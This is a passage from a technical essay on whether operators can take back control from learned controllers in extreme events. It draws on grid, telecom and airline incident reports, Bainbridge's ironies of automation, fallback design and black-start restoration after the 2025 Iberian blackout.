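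ENTSO-E lists no learned controller among the causes. The equipment followed fixed rules or waited for a person, so this was not an AI failure, but a learned controller might hand control back to operators in this kind of event. If one had been managing the reactors and had done so at 12:32:00, the operators would have had 84 seconds to find out which reactors were off, decide to reconnect them and do it. The panel recommends automatic control of the reactors, which supports the case for simple automation in events this fast.

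### Eight minutes in the Czech Republic

Operators had more time in a smaller blackout ten weeks later. ENTSO-E's *Grid Incident in Czech Republic on 4 July 2025* (2025) describes how a broken conductor took a 400 kV line out of service at 11:51:08. The grid met the N-1 rule, and the operators' software had calculated that losing this line would load a smaller line to 98.2 percent of its limit.

Then a stuck valve shut down a large coal-fired unit nearby, and the load on the smaller line rose to 143 percent. At 11:59:44, more than eight minutes after the first fault, an operator switched that line off. Three seconds later a relay opened one of the two remaining connections to the area, and the last one tripped almost immediately. The area was now cut off from the rest of the grid and about 1,800 MW short of generation. It collapsed in less than a second, and the country lost 28 percent of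 its electricity consumption.

ENTSO-E does not assign blame, and leaving the line in service at 143 percent would also have been risky. But a simulation of that one switching action would probably have shown that the other connections could not carry the load. Eight minutes is enough time for software to run the simulation and a person to read the result. An adviser might also have suggested cutting off some customers in the area first. If learned advisers can help in emergencies, they seem most likely to do so in events of this length.

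### An hour without alarms

On 14 August 2003, operators at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, had much more time but did not know they needed it. Their alarm software, which was conventional rather than a learned model, stalled shortly after 14:14. The first of their high-voltage lines to hit a tree went out at 15:05:41, and BTW Media puts the start of the uncontrollable cascade about an hour later. Investigators concluded that FirstEnergy could have prevented the blackout by disconnecting part of its system around Cleveland, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*.

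The official investigation, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, explains why nobody in the control room realised for over an hour that the computers had failed:

- The alarm system had no alarm for its own failure.
- Some chart recorders kept drawing the last valid reading as a flat line, and there is no sign that anyone noticed.
- When a neighbouring utility called about a line that had tripped and reconnected, FirstEnergy had no record of it. The operators used their outdated information to discount such reports.
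- The failing servers automatically paged the company's IT staff, who worked on the problem but did not tell the operators.

When the main server failed at 14:41, the alarm program moved to the backup computer still stalled, and the backup failed 13 minutes later. IT staff restarted the main server at 15:08 and saw nothing wrong in the diagnostics. The alarms were still frozen, but nobody checked with the control room.

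Most of the measurements were still good, but the alarms had stopped working without any warning to the operators, who did not know that they now had to spot trouble themselves. If they had known, they could have gone through the screens by hand, although this would have been slow.

### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation can make the operator's job harder. Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave people the rest, which include most of the unusual cases. The operator then has to handle those cases after months of mostly watching a screen. Bainbridge also asked who would notice when an alarm system stopped working.

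Monitoring an automated system does little to prepare operators to take it over. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct. Bainbridge pointed out that these skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring a machine may now be inexperienced at controlling it. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. She also worried that the first automated plants were relying on people who had learned to run them by hand, and that the next generation would not have that experience.

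Operators also need to know what the process has been doing recently. Bainbridge observed that people taking over manual control might arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process. Even 15 minutes is longer than the whole Czech incident and about ten times as long as the fast phase in Spain. An operator who has to act sooner can use very little information.

People also cannot make up for this by watching more carefully. Bainbridge cited laboratory studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened.

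Her paper also rejects graceful degradation as an aim for computers. She wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously", because a controller that compensates for a growing fault also hides it. Suppose the example town is running as an island and its gas plant is losing 1 MW of output a minute. The battery covers the loss, so the frequency stays normal and the operator can't see the fault from it. After ten minutes the battery reaches its 10 MW limit and the frequency starts to fall. The operator then has to take over a grid with a failing plant and no reserve.

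This does not rule out the four-mode design, but the controller should announce every change of mode and show how much of its capacity it is using. If the operator had seen the battery at 5 MW and rising, they would have had five minutes left to act.

Advisory systems avoid only part of the problem. Bainbridge thought that people following a computer's advice react more slowly than people who work out the steps themselves, and get no practice in thinking problems through.

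Her evidence came mostly from process plants and aircraft, and she did not measure how quickly grid operators take over. Such measurements still seem to be scarce. *Special Report for SC C2 Power System Operation and Control* (Oliveira, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026), a summary for CIGRE of recent work on control rooms, describes new training simulators, alarm assistants based on language models and preparations for storms, but gives no takeover times. The 2021 alarm competition set its ideal warning at 35 minutes without testing whether a person could use it. One real figure comes from the Czech incident, where the decisive switching action came eight and a half minutes after the first fault and made things worse.

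### Practice and earlier warnings

People usually reply that operators can keep their skills by practising. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in each shift, or simulator training where that was impractical. If the town's learned controller saves €1,000 a day, an hour of manual operation in every eight-hour shift would reduce the savings by about €125 a day, or €46,000 a year. That seems affordable for a company that plans to rely on operators taking over.

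Manual operation on quiet days mostly gives people practice with easy problems, so they need drills for the hard ones. The ENTSO-E panel recommends regular joint drills for grid operators and power producers. Czech grid operators have held an exercise simulating a large outage and will repeat it regularly, according to the energy regulator, ERÚ (2026). When a storm is forecast, operators can prepare more specifically. Oliveira and colleagues describe how British operators prepared for Storm Éowyn, partly on simulators, and adjusted reserves and the network layout in advance.

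But nobody can rehearse a fault that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. She also found it ironic to train operators to follow procedures and then rely on their intelligence when no procedure applies. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, extend her criticism to the remedies, including training and procedures, which they think can also make a problem worse. A drill can do this if it leaves a crew confident but prepared for the wrong event. Before April 2025, a Spanish crew could have practised for low frequency every month and still have been unprepared for a cascade of high voltage.

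Earlier warnings would help more than faster operators, if they come early enough for the slowest useful action. In Spain, the voltage rose by about 30 kV at some substations between 11:04 and 11:09, and two railway transformers disconnected. Red Eléctrica describes this as a possible prelude to what happened later. A warning at 11:09 would have left 83 minutes before the fast phase, which was slightly less than the gas plant needed to start but enough to review the reactors. However, Red Eléctrica also considers such voltage changes normal, so an alarm sensitive enough to catch them might go off on many ordinary days.

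Practice and warnings can therefore make it workable for operators to take back control when they have many minutes to respond. For failures that take seconds, Bainbridge thought a reliable automatic response was necessary whatever it cost. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant.

### What a handback should contain

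A good handback can save an operator some of the time it takes to find out what has happened. In the earlier example of the stormy evening, the town's controller holds its settings because its sensors disagree. Demand could rise by 2 MW a minute, so imports could reach the N-1 limit in ten minutes. If the hold begins at 18:20 and the gas plant takes four minutes to respond to a new instruction, the operator has until 18:26 to decide.

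| Item | Message to the operator | Why it matters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System state | At 18:19: demand 110 MW, imports 80 MW, gas 30 MW, both lines in service | Gives a starting point and its age |
| Last actions | Gas raised from 12 to 30 MW at 18:05; no commands since 18:20 | Stops the operator from undoing or repeating a step by mistake |
| What not to trust | Line flows no longer add up to demand; at least one sensor is wrong | A frozen reading can look valid, as in Ohio |
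| Time left | Decide by 18:26 | Shows whether there is time for a study or only for a quick choice |
| Default | If nobody answers, gas rises to 50 MW at 18:26 | Ensures that silence does not leave the town unprotected |

The default should be an action that does little harm if it proves unnecessary. Here, the extra 20 MW of gas costs €1,000 an hour more than imports. Disconnecting a line would be a much worse default, as the Czech incident shows.

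An operator also has to confirm that they have taken over, because otherwise the operator and the controller might each wait for the other to act. The message can't depend entirely on the controller, so a separate device should check for a signal from it every few seconds and sound an alarm if the signals stop. FirstEnergy had no such check on its alarm software.

When people have less than a minute to take over, the system's default action effectively determines what happens. Engineers should therefore test that default as carefully as any other automatic controller, even if the design documents say that a person is in charge.

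### A thousand requests at once

Plans for handing control back to people often assume one controller and one attentive person. But a large event can cause hundreds of machines to send requests for help at once. This happened to Waymo's driverless taxis in December 2025, when a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but occasionally ask for confirmation that their choice is safe. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Requests rose sharply, a backlog built up, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. One resident told Fortune (2025) that five Waymos were crowding the intersection outside his apartment. The company eventually paused the service and directed its cars to pull over, then brought them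 back to their depots in waves.

Waymo had introduced these confirmation requests as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and considers that they worked in smaller outages. It does not say how many requests it received or how many people were answering them, but an invented example shows how such a system fails. If N requests arrive together, each takes s minutes, and m people answer them, the time to clear them all is

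t = Ns / m

If 1,000 units each send one request and 10 staff take 2 minutes per request, the staff need t = 200 minutes to clear them all. They clear 50 requests in the first 10 minutes and 600 in two hours, which leaves 400 units still waiting.

On an ordinary day, the same team could look more than large enough. If each unit asks for help once every ten hours, 100 requests arrive an hour and the team can answer 300. If an outage makes each unit ask twice an hour, 2,000 requests arrive an hour and the backlog grows by 1,700 an hour. Clearing 1,000 simultaneous requests in 10 minutes would take 200 people, most of whom would be idle on other days.

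Reducing the number of requests is more practical. Waymo has begun to give its cars information about regional outages so that they hesitate less at intersections where the traffic lights are out. In effect, this answers the shared part of the cars' question once for the whole fleet. The order of answers matters too. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular cars first, which is hard if they handle each car separately.

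A power company could have the same problem. Suppose a storm makes the controllers in 40 towns hand back control at once, leaving ten minutes to respond, and each of the two operators on duty needs five minutes per town. They can deal with four towns in time, and the controllers in the other 36 will follow their defaults. The operators could instead send one instruction to all 40, but a mistake would affect every town. Even a sensible instruction would disturb the wider grid if all the controllers carried it out in the same minute, so the company should stagger the actions, including the defaults.

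### Measuring takeover

Simulator trials with working operators could settle much of the question of whether people can take over in time. Crews would supervise a learned controller for several months. One group would also run the grid by hand during every shift, a second would do regular drills, and a third would only monitor. Researchers would then hand control back without warning, leaving crews 1, 10 or 45 minutes to act. Some handbacks would involve a frozen sensor or affect several towns at once, and some would involve a fault that no crew had practised.

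The main measure should be how often each crew keeps the simulated grid running, compared with the automatic default acting alone. Reaction time by itself could mislead, since a quick wrong action would count as a success. Distinguishing an 80 percent success rate from a 50 percent one would take roughly 40 independent handbacks per group for each warning time, or about 360 for three groups and three warning times. A single utility probably has too few crews for that, but several could share a simulator and a set of scenarios. The French grid operator plans to have an experimental control room ready from 2028, which might be a suitable place to start.

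If trained crews with ten minutes' warning do clearly better than the controller's default response, handing control back to them is a reasonable plan for events that allow that much warning. If they do no better, utilities should spend the money on improving the default.

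## Whether the fallback survives the same event in telecoms and logistics

If people can't act in time, the automatic default or fallback controller has to work during the extreme event, when the equipment it relies on may also be failing.

Suppose the example town's learned controller fails in one storm out of 100, and so does its fallback. If the failures are independent, the town loses both in one storm out of 10,000. But suppose both controllers get their measurements over the same data link. The chance of losing both is then

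P = s + (1 − s)pq

where p and q are the chances that each controller fails for its own reasons, and s is the chance that the storm takes out something both need. If one storm in 20 cuts the link, P is just over 5 percent, about 500 times the independent figure. A fallback ten times as reliable would make almost no difference, because nearly all the risk comes from the link.

Telecom and logistics companies have had several failures of this kind, and investigators have documented some of them in detail. Most involved conventional automation.

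### Safe settings for a mobile network

Mobile networks need constant adjustment. Software changes the transmit power and antenna tilt of base stations, decides when a phone should move from one cell to the next, and switches off radio equipment at night to save electricity. Operators want to automate more of this work. *Autonomous networks are one thing* (Pearce, 2026) reports a push to run networks with AI agents. Deutsche Telekom wants its networks to become increasingly autonomous but will keep human approval for critical changes, according to *Deutsche Telekom expands agentic AI from RAN to network-wide automation* (Tomás, 2026).

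The simplest safe default is to freeze the settings. A base station that stops receiving instructions can usually keep handling calls with its last settings, though less efficiently. An alternative is local operation, in which each station adjusts itself using its own measurements.

Freezing the last settings can go wrong if they suited a different hour. Suppose a site has four radio channels and the software switches off three of them at 2 a.m. If the link to the software fails at 3 a.m., the site will have only a quarter of its capacity for the morning rush. Switching everything on would fix that, but in a blackout it would drain the battery sooner. The site can detect whether it has mains power, so a rule stored on site could turn on all channels when it does and keep only voice and text when it doesn't.

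### Rogers and its repair network

On 8 July 2022, an outage at Rogers, a Canadian telecom company, cut off mobile, home internet and business services across the country for about 26 hours, affecting more than 12 million customers. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), written for the Canadian regulator, traces the outage to 4:43 a.m., when staff deleted a filter that limited how much routing information one group of routers passed to the core routers. The core routers had no overload limit of their own, and by 4:58 the excess routing information had disabled them.

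Engineers normally reach a faulty router through a separate management network. At Rogers, this network ran over the same core that had just failed, and the operations centre had no backup connection from another company. Most staff also relied on Rogers for their phones and home internet, so the company struggled to assemble its crisis team. It began sending other operators' SIM cards to remote sites almost five hours after the outage started. Without the routers' error logs, engineers needed about 14 hours to find the cause. They initially misdiagnosed the fault, partly because they had made several changes that night.

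The outage also cut off many emergency calls. Rogers' radio masts were still transmitting, so many phones stayed connected to them instead of switching to a competitor's network. Those customers might have been better off if the masts had stopped transmitting, which illustrates why Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously".

A risk-scoring algorithm contributed to the failure, although Xona Partners do not describe any learned component in it. The change was the sixth phase of a seven-phase upgrade that Rogers had initially rated high risk. The algorithm gave weight to earlier successes, so it rated this phase low risk, and staff did not have to test the change in a laboratory or get higher approval. The five successful phases were weak evidence about the sixth, which did something different. A utility could make the same mistake by relaxing its supervision of a learned controller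 after two quiet years.

People also misjudge such changes when no algorithm is involved. Optus, an Australian operator, had assessed a firewall upgrade as low risk, but the upgrade blocked emergency calls in September 2025. TelSoc's *Schott review details chain of failures behind Optus September outage* reports that the independent review found "at least ten mistakes" by Optus and its contractor Nokia. The outage is therefore mainly evidence about human error rather than automation.

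### Batteries in the Iberian blackout

The April 2025 blackout showed how long mobile networks can run without the grid. *From Vulnerability to Resilience* (Kehoe, 2025) used signal scans from phones in Portugal to estimate how many users had no service.

| Operator | Highest share of users without service | How the loss developed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MEO | Just over 16% | Slowly, because many sites had large batteries |
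| NOS | Nearly 30% | Peaked early and stayed there until power returned |
| Vodafone | Almost 70% | In steps as batteries ran out, peaking after about eight hours |
| DIGI | More than 90% | Within four hours, then lasted more than a day |

All four operators reduced service in similar planned steps. They switched off 5G, which uses a lot of power, gave priority to voice and text, and lowered transmit power where few people were using the network. The large differences between operators came mostly from their batteries and generators, though Kehoe suspects that DIGI also lost central equipment in Lisbon. This account includes no learned component, and even an excellent one could have done little to keep a site running once its battery was empty.

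The blackout also increased the load on the mobile networks. Home Wi-Fi stopped working, so people switched to mobile data just as the operators were trying to save power. A fallback sized for ordinary demand would have been too small even with full batteries.

Data centres in Spain and Portugal switched to backup power and kept running. Even so, traffic at four major internet exchange points fell by 33 to 70 percent, according to *SPARC* (2026), probably because many homes, offices and local networks had no power. Portugal's grid took 12 hours to return and Spain's took 16, while the industry standard requires a data centre to store 12 hours of fuel. A Spanish site with exactly that much could have run out of fuel four hours before the grid was fully restored.

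Older equipment can provide a simpler fallback. During the Rogers outage, some emergency calls got through on 2G and 3G while the core was working intermittently, but 4G depended completely on the core. *The Role of Legacy Mobile Networks in Infrastructure Resilience* (2025) studies the value of older networks in the floods in southern Brazil, where the number of active users fell by about half. Median download speed fell from 119.5 to 101.2 megabits per second in the critical phase, then to 69.5 during the recovery, so the backup capacity was still needed after the peak. Operators in many countries are shutting down 2G and 3G, usually for good commercial reasons, and should check what will replace them in an emergency.

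### How a backup clock disrupted Telstra

In Australia, a substitute clock caused an outage that automation then spread. Mobile equipment has to agree on the date, partly because devices use it to check security certificates. Telstra, the country's largest operator, distributed the time from the national measurement institute through layers of servers. A 2020 upgrade let the servers choose among any time sources they could find. Technology Audit Partners' *Findings Report on the July 8th Telstra Outage* (2026) explains that this allowed loops, in which a server took its time from a device it was supplying.

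In October 2025 the Melbourne server kept losing its connection to its time source in Sydney, so staff connected it to a GPS card in the same chassis instead. They did not document the change properly. Telstra had earlier decided that the card didn't need a software update because it wasn't the main time source, and nobody revisited that decision.

On 8 July 2026 technicians replaced the chassis to repair a power fault. GPS counts weeks with a number that returns to zero after 1,024 weeks. When the card restarted, it used the previous cycle and reported a date in November 2006. Other servers picked up the wrong date and passed it around the loops until most sources reported it. Telstra's network equipment accepts the majority's date, which protects against one bad clock only if the clocks are independent.

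At its peak, the fault affected about 45 percent of calls and data sessions, according to TelSoc's *CommsDay Story of the Week* (2026). Telstra made welfare checks after 604 unsuccessful emergency calls. The first alarms came at 4:20 a.m., but staff did not isolate the Melbourne server until 7:11. The standard monitoring tools did not show the time servers' alarms, and the two engineers who knew most about the night's work were on mandatory rest. Telstra accepts in *What we've learned from the external investigation of our July outage* that it had not treated timing as a critical function.

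The same fault could cause errors in a learned component, although Technology Audit Partners do not describe one. Going back 1,024 weeks leaves the day of the week unchanged. A demand model in Melbourne would have received a Wednesday in late November, in spring instead of winter, and each input would have looked normal. A fallback using the same clock would also have had the wrong date. A fixed rule that rejects any large jump backwards in time would have caught the error.

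A blackout could expose hidden faults like this one in many places at once, because it forces so much equipment to restart.

### Satellite timing in a geomagnetic storm

A geomagnetic storm can disturb satellite clocks for many networks at once. Receivers on the ground get the time from radio signals that pass through the ionosphere, the electrically charged part of the upper atmosphere. A storm changes the number of electrons along the way, and the extra delay is

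Δt = 40.3N / (cf²)

where N is the number of extra electrons in a column one square metre across, c is the speed of light and f is the signal's frequency. At the main civilian GPS frequency of about 1.575 GHz, an extra 10¹⁸ electrons delay the signal by 54 nanoseconds. Many 4G and 5G networks send and receive on the same channel in turns, and their base stations typically have to stay within 1.5 microseconds of a common time. The delay uses less than 4 percent of that tolerance.

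The problem is more serious when receivers lose the signal altogether, either because it fluctuates too strongly or because bursts of radio noise from the Sun drown it out. A base station then has to keep time with its own oscillator. If the oscillator's frequency is wrong by a fraction y, the clock will be wrong by yt after a time t. An error of one part in ten billion uses up the 1.5 microseconds in about four hours, and an oscillator ten times as accurate lasts about 42 hours. Receivers often regain the signal between disturbances, so even the less accurate oscillator may get through many storms.

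Frozen settings are unsafe once a station's clock has drifted too far, because the station will transmit while its neighbours are trying to receive. The station should shut down the affected channels or switch to time delivered over fibre from an atomic clock. Some grid systems use satellite time to compare measurements from distant substations, so a learned controller and its fallback could both lose those comparisons in the same storm.

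### Southwest falls behind events

In December 2022, Winter Storm Elliott disrupted airlines across the United States. Most recovered within a few days, but Southwest cancelled about 16,900 flights over the Christmas holidays and stranded more than two million passengers.

The storm had left crews and aircraft in the wrong cities. Southwest's software for reassigning crews could not keep up with the number of changes, so staff tried to do the work by hand. Crew members waited on hold for hours to tell the company where they were. Managers said schedulers would make good progress on a new plan, and then the next disruption would undo it.

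A simple model shows why this is so hard to escape. Suppose a new plan takes T hours to prepare, and changes that would ruin it arrive at random, on average λ times an hour. The chance that the plan is still valid when it is finished is

P = e^(−λT)

On an ordinary day, the software might take half an hour to make a plan and a serious change might come every 10 hours, so 95 percent of plans would survive. In the storm, a manual plan might take 6 hours, with a serious change every 3 hours. Only about 14 percent of plans would survive, and the team would need an average of 44 hours to produce a usable one. If doubling the staff halved the preparation time, that average would fall to about 8 hours, so a manual team half the size it needs to be can be almost useless.

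Southwest eventually cut its schedule to roughly a third of normal for several days, which gave the schedulers fewer flights to plan and fewer changes to handle. The airline returned to nearly normal service on 30 December.

Public accounts describe the software as conventional optimisation, with no learned component. A learned scheduler might have produced plans faster, which would have helped a lot in this model. But it would have needed the crews' locations, and Southwest had lost track of many crews.

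### Learned systems in logistics

Waymo's driverless taxis do use learned software, so their trouble in the San Francisco power cut is a more direct test. Their onboard default for dark traffic lights mostly worked, but their optional requests for human confirmation became the bottleneck.

A delivery company could use a similar default by storing each driver's latest route on their device. If the routing system failed, drivers could finish their rounds, though they would not learn about newly closed roads.

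Learned forecasts can fail while power and communications still work, as the models that predicted order details did during the pandemic. When the model for payment terms became unreliable, a company could in principle have asked clerks to enter the terms by hand, but only if it still employed enough clerks who knew how. After automation has performed well for years, a company no longer has a reason to keep them.

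The physical lessons from all these cases apply to learned controllers, which need power, data links, clocks and staff like other software. Repair may be quite different. Rogers could restore a deleted filter once engineers had identified the problem, but a neural network's bad decisions rarely come from one setting that an engineer can correct. Operators can switch the controller off or return to an earlier version, but the earlier version helps only if it handles the new conditions better. The telecom cases can't show how often a learned controller would cause such an outage, because none of them is known to have involved one.

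### Shared forecasts in microgrids

In *Organising AI for safety*, Gazos, Kahn and colleagues (2025) looked at the dependence that AI itself might add to a microgrid. The team of sociologists and computer scientists reviewed research on AI for forecasting, detecting faults and managing energy. They compared the proposals using five characteristics taken from theories of accidents, including how many components affect one another in unexpected ways, how much time there is to intervene, and whether control is central or local.

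Short-term demand forecasting is called a common-mode function because several other functions depend on it. An accurate forecast gives the other controllers more time to react, but a bad one can mislead them all at once.

Suppose the example town's demand reaches 105 MW, above its N-1 limit of 100 MW, but the forecast is 80 MW. The learned controller does not start the gas plant. A safety filter that uses the same forecast approves this decision, and a fallback that acts on forecast demand does nothing either. All three layers of protection fail because they rely on the same forecast. A fallback that measured the actual flow on the lines would detect the 105 MW and start the plant.

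Adding more AI can make this worse. Energy management depends on forecasting and fault detection, and Gazos and colleagues found that researchers had mostly studied AI for these three tasks separately. If all three use opaque models, an error in one could spread to the others.

Local control avoids a single point of failure and responds faster, but local controllers can't see the whole system and need reliable communication to coordinate. The paper recommends combining local and central control and mapping the dependencies between AI modules. As a fallback for the main controller, it suggests using a conventional program or having local controllers temporarily share the task. It also recommends a way to stop operations safely so that people can investigate.

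This was a desk study of papers published up to July 2022, and it excluded external events such as storms. It is good evidence about where to look for shared dependence, but it can't be used to estimate how often such failures would happen or how much harm they would do.

### Rules for a fallback that works

The fallback should have its own power and communications, and engineers should trace both back to their source. Xona Partners recommends a management network that is physically and logically separate from the one carrying customers' data, with backup connections from other companies. But a backup from another company can fail in the same event. In the Iberian blackout, a repair crew with a backup SIM from DIGI would probably have lost service within four hours, while a crew with a SIM from MEO would have had a much better chance of keeping it. Vodafone and NOS also share many rural sites,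 so a crew carrying SIMs from both could lose both connections if a shared site failed.

Each device should also have a default it can carry out without receiving a message. One useful method is to make every command temporary. Some routers can undo a configuration change unless an engineer confirms it within a set time. Rogers had not set this up, although it is unclear whether it would have prevented the outage. The town could similarly have each command from the learned controller to its battery expire after ten minutes. If no new command arrived, the battery would start responding to the local frequency, which it can measure itself.

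Companies should have enough manual capacity for the worst day they intend to survive, including the extra work that day creates. Southwest's experience suggests they can either keep more trained people available or decide in advance which services to cut so that the available staff can handle the rest. Cutting services early is cheaper than keeping hundreds of schedulers idle, but it won't help if the work needs rare expertise. A company in Telstra's position therefore also needs a rested specialist on call whenever others are working on a critical system.

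### Who pays for the spare capacity

The main objection to these rules is cost. Rogers planned to spend C$261 million on separate core networks for its mobile and fixed-line services. Xona Partners considers the old shared core a normal design choice rather than a flaw, and notes that running two cores adds complexity and cost.

Suppose the new core lasts ten years and an outage like that of 2022 would otherwise happen once every 20 years. There is about a 50 percent chance that the company will need the separation, so to break even, the separation has to prevent at least C$522 million of damage in such an outage, or about C$43 per affected customer. Rogers gave its customers credits of around C$150 million after the 2022 outage, so avoiding credits alone would not cover the company's cost. Separation might still be worth the cost for Canada, because shops, hospitals and banks also lost service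 and bore much of the cost.

Other precautions cost so little that the objection hardly applies. Rogers could have set an overload limit on its routers and given more of its staff SIM cards from other operators. Telstra could have updated the GPS card. Technology Audit Partners heard that budget priorities had constrained the timing team's choices. They found no documents confirming this, but thought the circumstances were consistent with it.

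Better data could settle the argument over more expensive measures such as batteries. Regulators could require operators to report how many hours of backup each site has, what that backup costs, and how many customer-hours of service they lose in each power cut. Comparing similar sites during the same event would give a rough cost per customer-hour saved, which regulators could weigh against the harm from a lost hour, including failed emergency calls. The Iberian blackout provides only a handful of operators to compare, but smaller regional power cuts happen every year and would add many more sites. If protection as good as MEO's costs only a few euros per customer each year, cost would be a weak reason to leave mobile sites without it, though it might still be a good reason not to build a second core network.

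## Black start and the return of the learned controller

Batteries and separate communication links can keep some equipment running through a blackout, but operators still have to restart the grid itself. If a company took its learned controller out of service during the collapse, it also has to decide when the controller may act again.

### How operators restart a dead grid

Most large power plants can't start by themselves, because their pumps, fans and control systems need electricity. A black start begins with the few that can, often hydroelectric plants that need only a battery or a small diesel generator to get going. NESO's *Future-Proofing GB's Power System* outlines the British procedure, and the steps are much the same elsewhere:

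1. Operators start a plant that needs no outside supply.
2. They energise a path of lines from it to larger plants, which can then run their own pumps and fans. Unloaded lines push the voltage up, so operators energise as few as possible.
3. They connect some customers early, because the plants need a load to run steadily. The plants and customers now form an island.
4. They add generation and customers in blocks and let the frequency settle after each one.
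5. They join neighbouring islands once both are large and steady enough.
6. They connect the enlarged island to neighbouring grids that still have power.

Joining islands takes care because each has its own frequency. If one runs at 50.0 Hz and the other at 50.1 Hz, their voltage waves drift in and out of step every

T = 1 / |f₁ − f₂| = 10 seconds

The islands join smoothly if the breaker closes when their waves are aligned, but closing it five seconds later causes a surge that could bring down both. Operators therefore match the frequencies and voltages first, and a relay usually checks the alignment before the breaker closes.

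Operators can also start from the last step, if a neighbouring grid still has power to send.

### Restoring Spain and Portugal

Spain and Portugal restored power in opposite orders after the collapse at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. Spain began with power from France and Morocco and added black starts later, while Portugal began with two self-starting plants and later got help from Spain (Gouverneur, 2025, *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025*).

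Spain's written restoration plans relied on hydroelectric plants in seven zones. According to the Spanish government's *Informe no confidencial Comité de análisis 28A*, the three main electrical islands instead grew from the borders, in Catalonia and the Basque Country with French support and in the south with Moroccan support. The table combines the government's times with those from SEP (the Polish association of electrical engineers), Power Peak Digest's *Spain-Portugal blackout 2025* (2025), and *Blackout and System Restoration on the Iberian Peninsula* by Linnert, Burlakin and colleagues (2025).

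| Time | Step |
| --- | --- |
| 12:35 and 12:43 | Portugal's operator asks a hydroelectric plant and a gas plant to black start |
| 12:44 | France energises a first line into Spain |
| 13:07 | The first Spanish customers return, drawing 31 MW |
| 14:34 | The supply from Morocco trips, and operators have to restart the southern island |
| 15:14 | The first Spanish thermal plant connects |
| 15:30 | Spain has eight black-start islands |
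| 17:49 to 19:53 | Spanish operators join the main islands |
| 18:36 | Portugal receives power from Spain |
| About 23:00 | Spain has restored 51 percent of demand |
| 00:22 | Portugal's transmission grid is fully restored |
| 04:00 | Spain's transmission grid is fully restored |
| 07:00 | Spain has restored 99.95 percent of demand |

The last two steps also appear in the account by Red Eléctrica (2025).

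Many of the planned black starts failed. Power Magazine reports unsuccessful attempts in Galicia, eastern Asturias, Cantabria, Levante, Toledo and Andalusia, and operators then had to re-energise these areas from neighbouring zones. The government found that several plants required to start on their own could not do so stably and joined only when voltage arrived from outside. Some lines also tripped repeatedly.

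Communication failures slowed the work. Voice systems failed at distribution companies and power plants, though the transmission operators' systems kept working. Some distribution companies had voltage at a substation and permission to reconnect customers but could not operate the switches remotely, so they had to send crews by road. Meanwhile, public mobile networks were losing sites as batteries ran out.

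Operators could neither see nor control much of the small-scale solar generation, and when it reconnected by itself, it could upset an island they had only just balanced.

The expert panel's recommendations, in ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), cover black-start capability, testing, communication and reconnection. Power Magazine gives the main ones:

- realistic tests of black starts and island operation every three years
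- clear rules for reconnecting small-scale solar
- joint training for grid operators and major grid users at least every three years
- at least 24 hours of voice and data links that do not depend on public networks

Twenty-four hours would have covered the Spanish restoration, which took about 18.5 hours, but it might be too short elsewhere. By the end of 2026, for example, NESO must be able to restore 60 percent of each British region's demand within 24 hours and all of it within five days.

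### What ordinary training leaves out

During a restoration, even the network's basic shape differs from the training data. A controller might have one input for grid frequency, but at 15:30 Spain had at least eight frequencies, one for each island. An action that helps one island may do nothing for another, and a breaker that was closed in every training example may now separate two islands.

Measurements can be missing or implausible. Linnert and colleagues found that published hourly data showed about 10 GW of demand in Spain during the blackout, which they could not conclusively explain. A controller that relied on this figure would have scheduled generation for customers who had no power. A controller that used electricity prices would also have had trouble, because Spain suspended its electricity market.

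Forecasts can stay wrong after power is restored. At noon on 29 April, five hours after nearly all demand had returned, Spanish solar plants were delivering only about half of their day-ahead forecast. The weather forecast may have been accurate, but a model that converts sunshine into megawatts will still predict too much if some plants have not reconnected or have orders to limit their output.

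The blackout also affects later forecasts if the model uses past demand as an input. The French demand model from the lockdown study uses the previous day's demand, so a similar model in Spain would have received blackout figures from 12:33 on 29 April until about 07:00 the next day. If it also used demand from a week earlier, it would have received them again on 5 and 6 May. Engineers can replace these figures with estimates if they remember to.

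Restoration also has different priorities from normal operation. By 14:46, all of Spain's nuclear plants had outside power for their auxiliary systems, although none of them would generate electricity that day. A controller trained to minimise cost, or to reconnect as many megawatts as possible, would have little reason to give those plants priority.

### One feeder and a 15 MW limit

Suppose operators want to reconnect a feeder, a local line that supplies several thousand homes. It normally draws 10 MW at this hour, mostly for electric heating. Each heater usually runs about half the time, and different heaters run at different times. After six hours without power, every home is cold, so all the heaters switch on together and the feeder draws 20 MW, an effect engineers call cold load pickup.

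The island has about 150 MW of generation. When the feeder connects, the generators slow down until their controls can raise the power. In a simplified model, the frequency falls by

Δf = f₀P² / (4Ec)

where f₀ is the normal frequency, P is the size of the new load, E is the energy stored in the spinning generators and c is how fast they can raise their output. With 50 Hz, 600 megawatt-seconds of stored energy and 5 MW a second:

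| Load that returns | Fall in frequency | Lowest frequency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 MW | 0.42 Hz | 49.58 Hz |
| 15 MW | 0.94 Hz | 49.06 Hz |
| 20 MW | 1.67 Hz | 48.33 Hz |

Spanish relays start to cut off customers at 49 Hz, so the island can accept a step of about 15 MW. A forecast trained on normal days predicts that the feeder will draw 10 MW, and software that relies on it approves the connection. The feeder then draws 20 MW. Relays cut off some of the customers who were just reconnected, and the island may collapse if the cuts don't restore the balance.

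A safety filter that used the same forecast would not help, but a crude rule would. If operators assume that any feeder returns at twice its normal load after a long outage, they will split this one in half and connect 10 MW at a time. They should then expect the whole feeder's load to fall towards its normal 10 MW as the homes warm up, and lower the generators' output to match.

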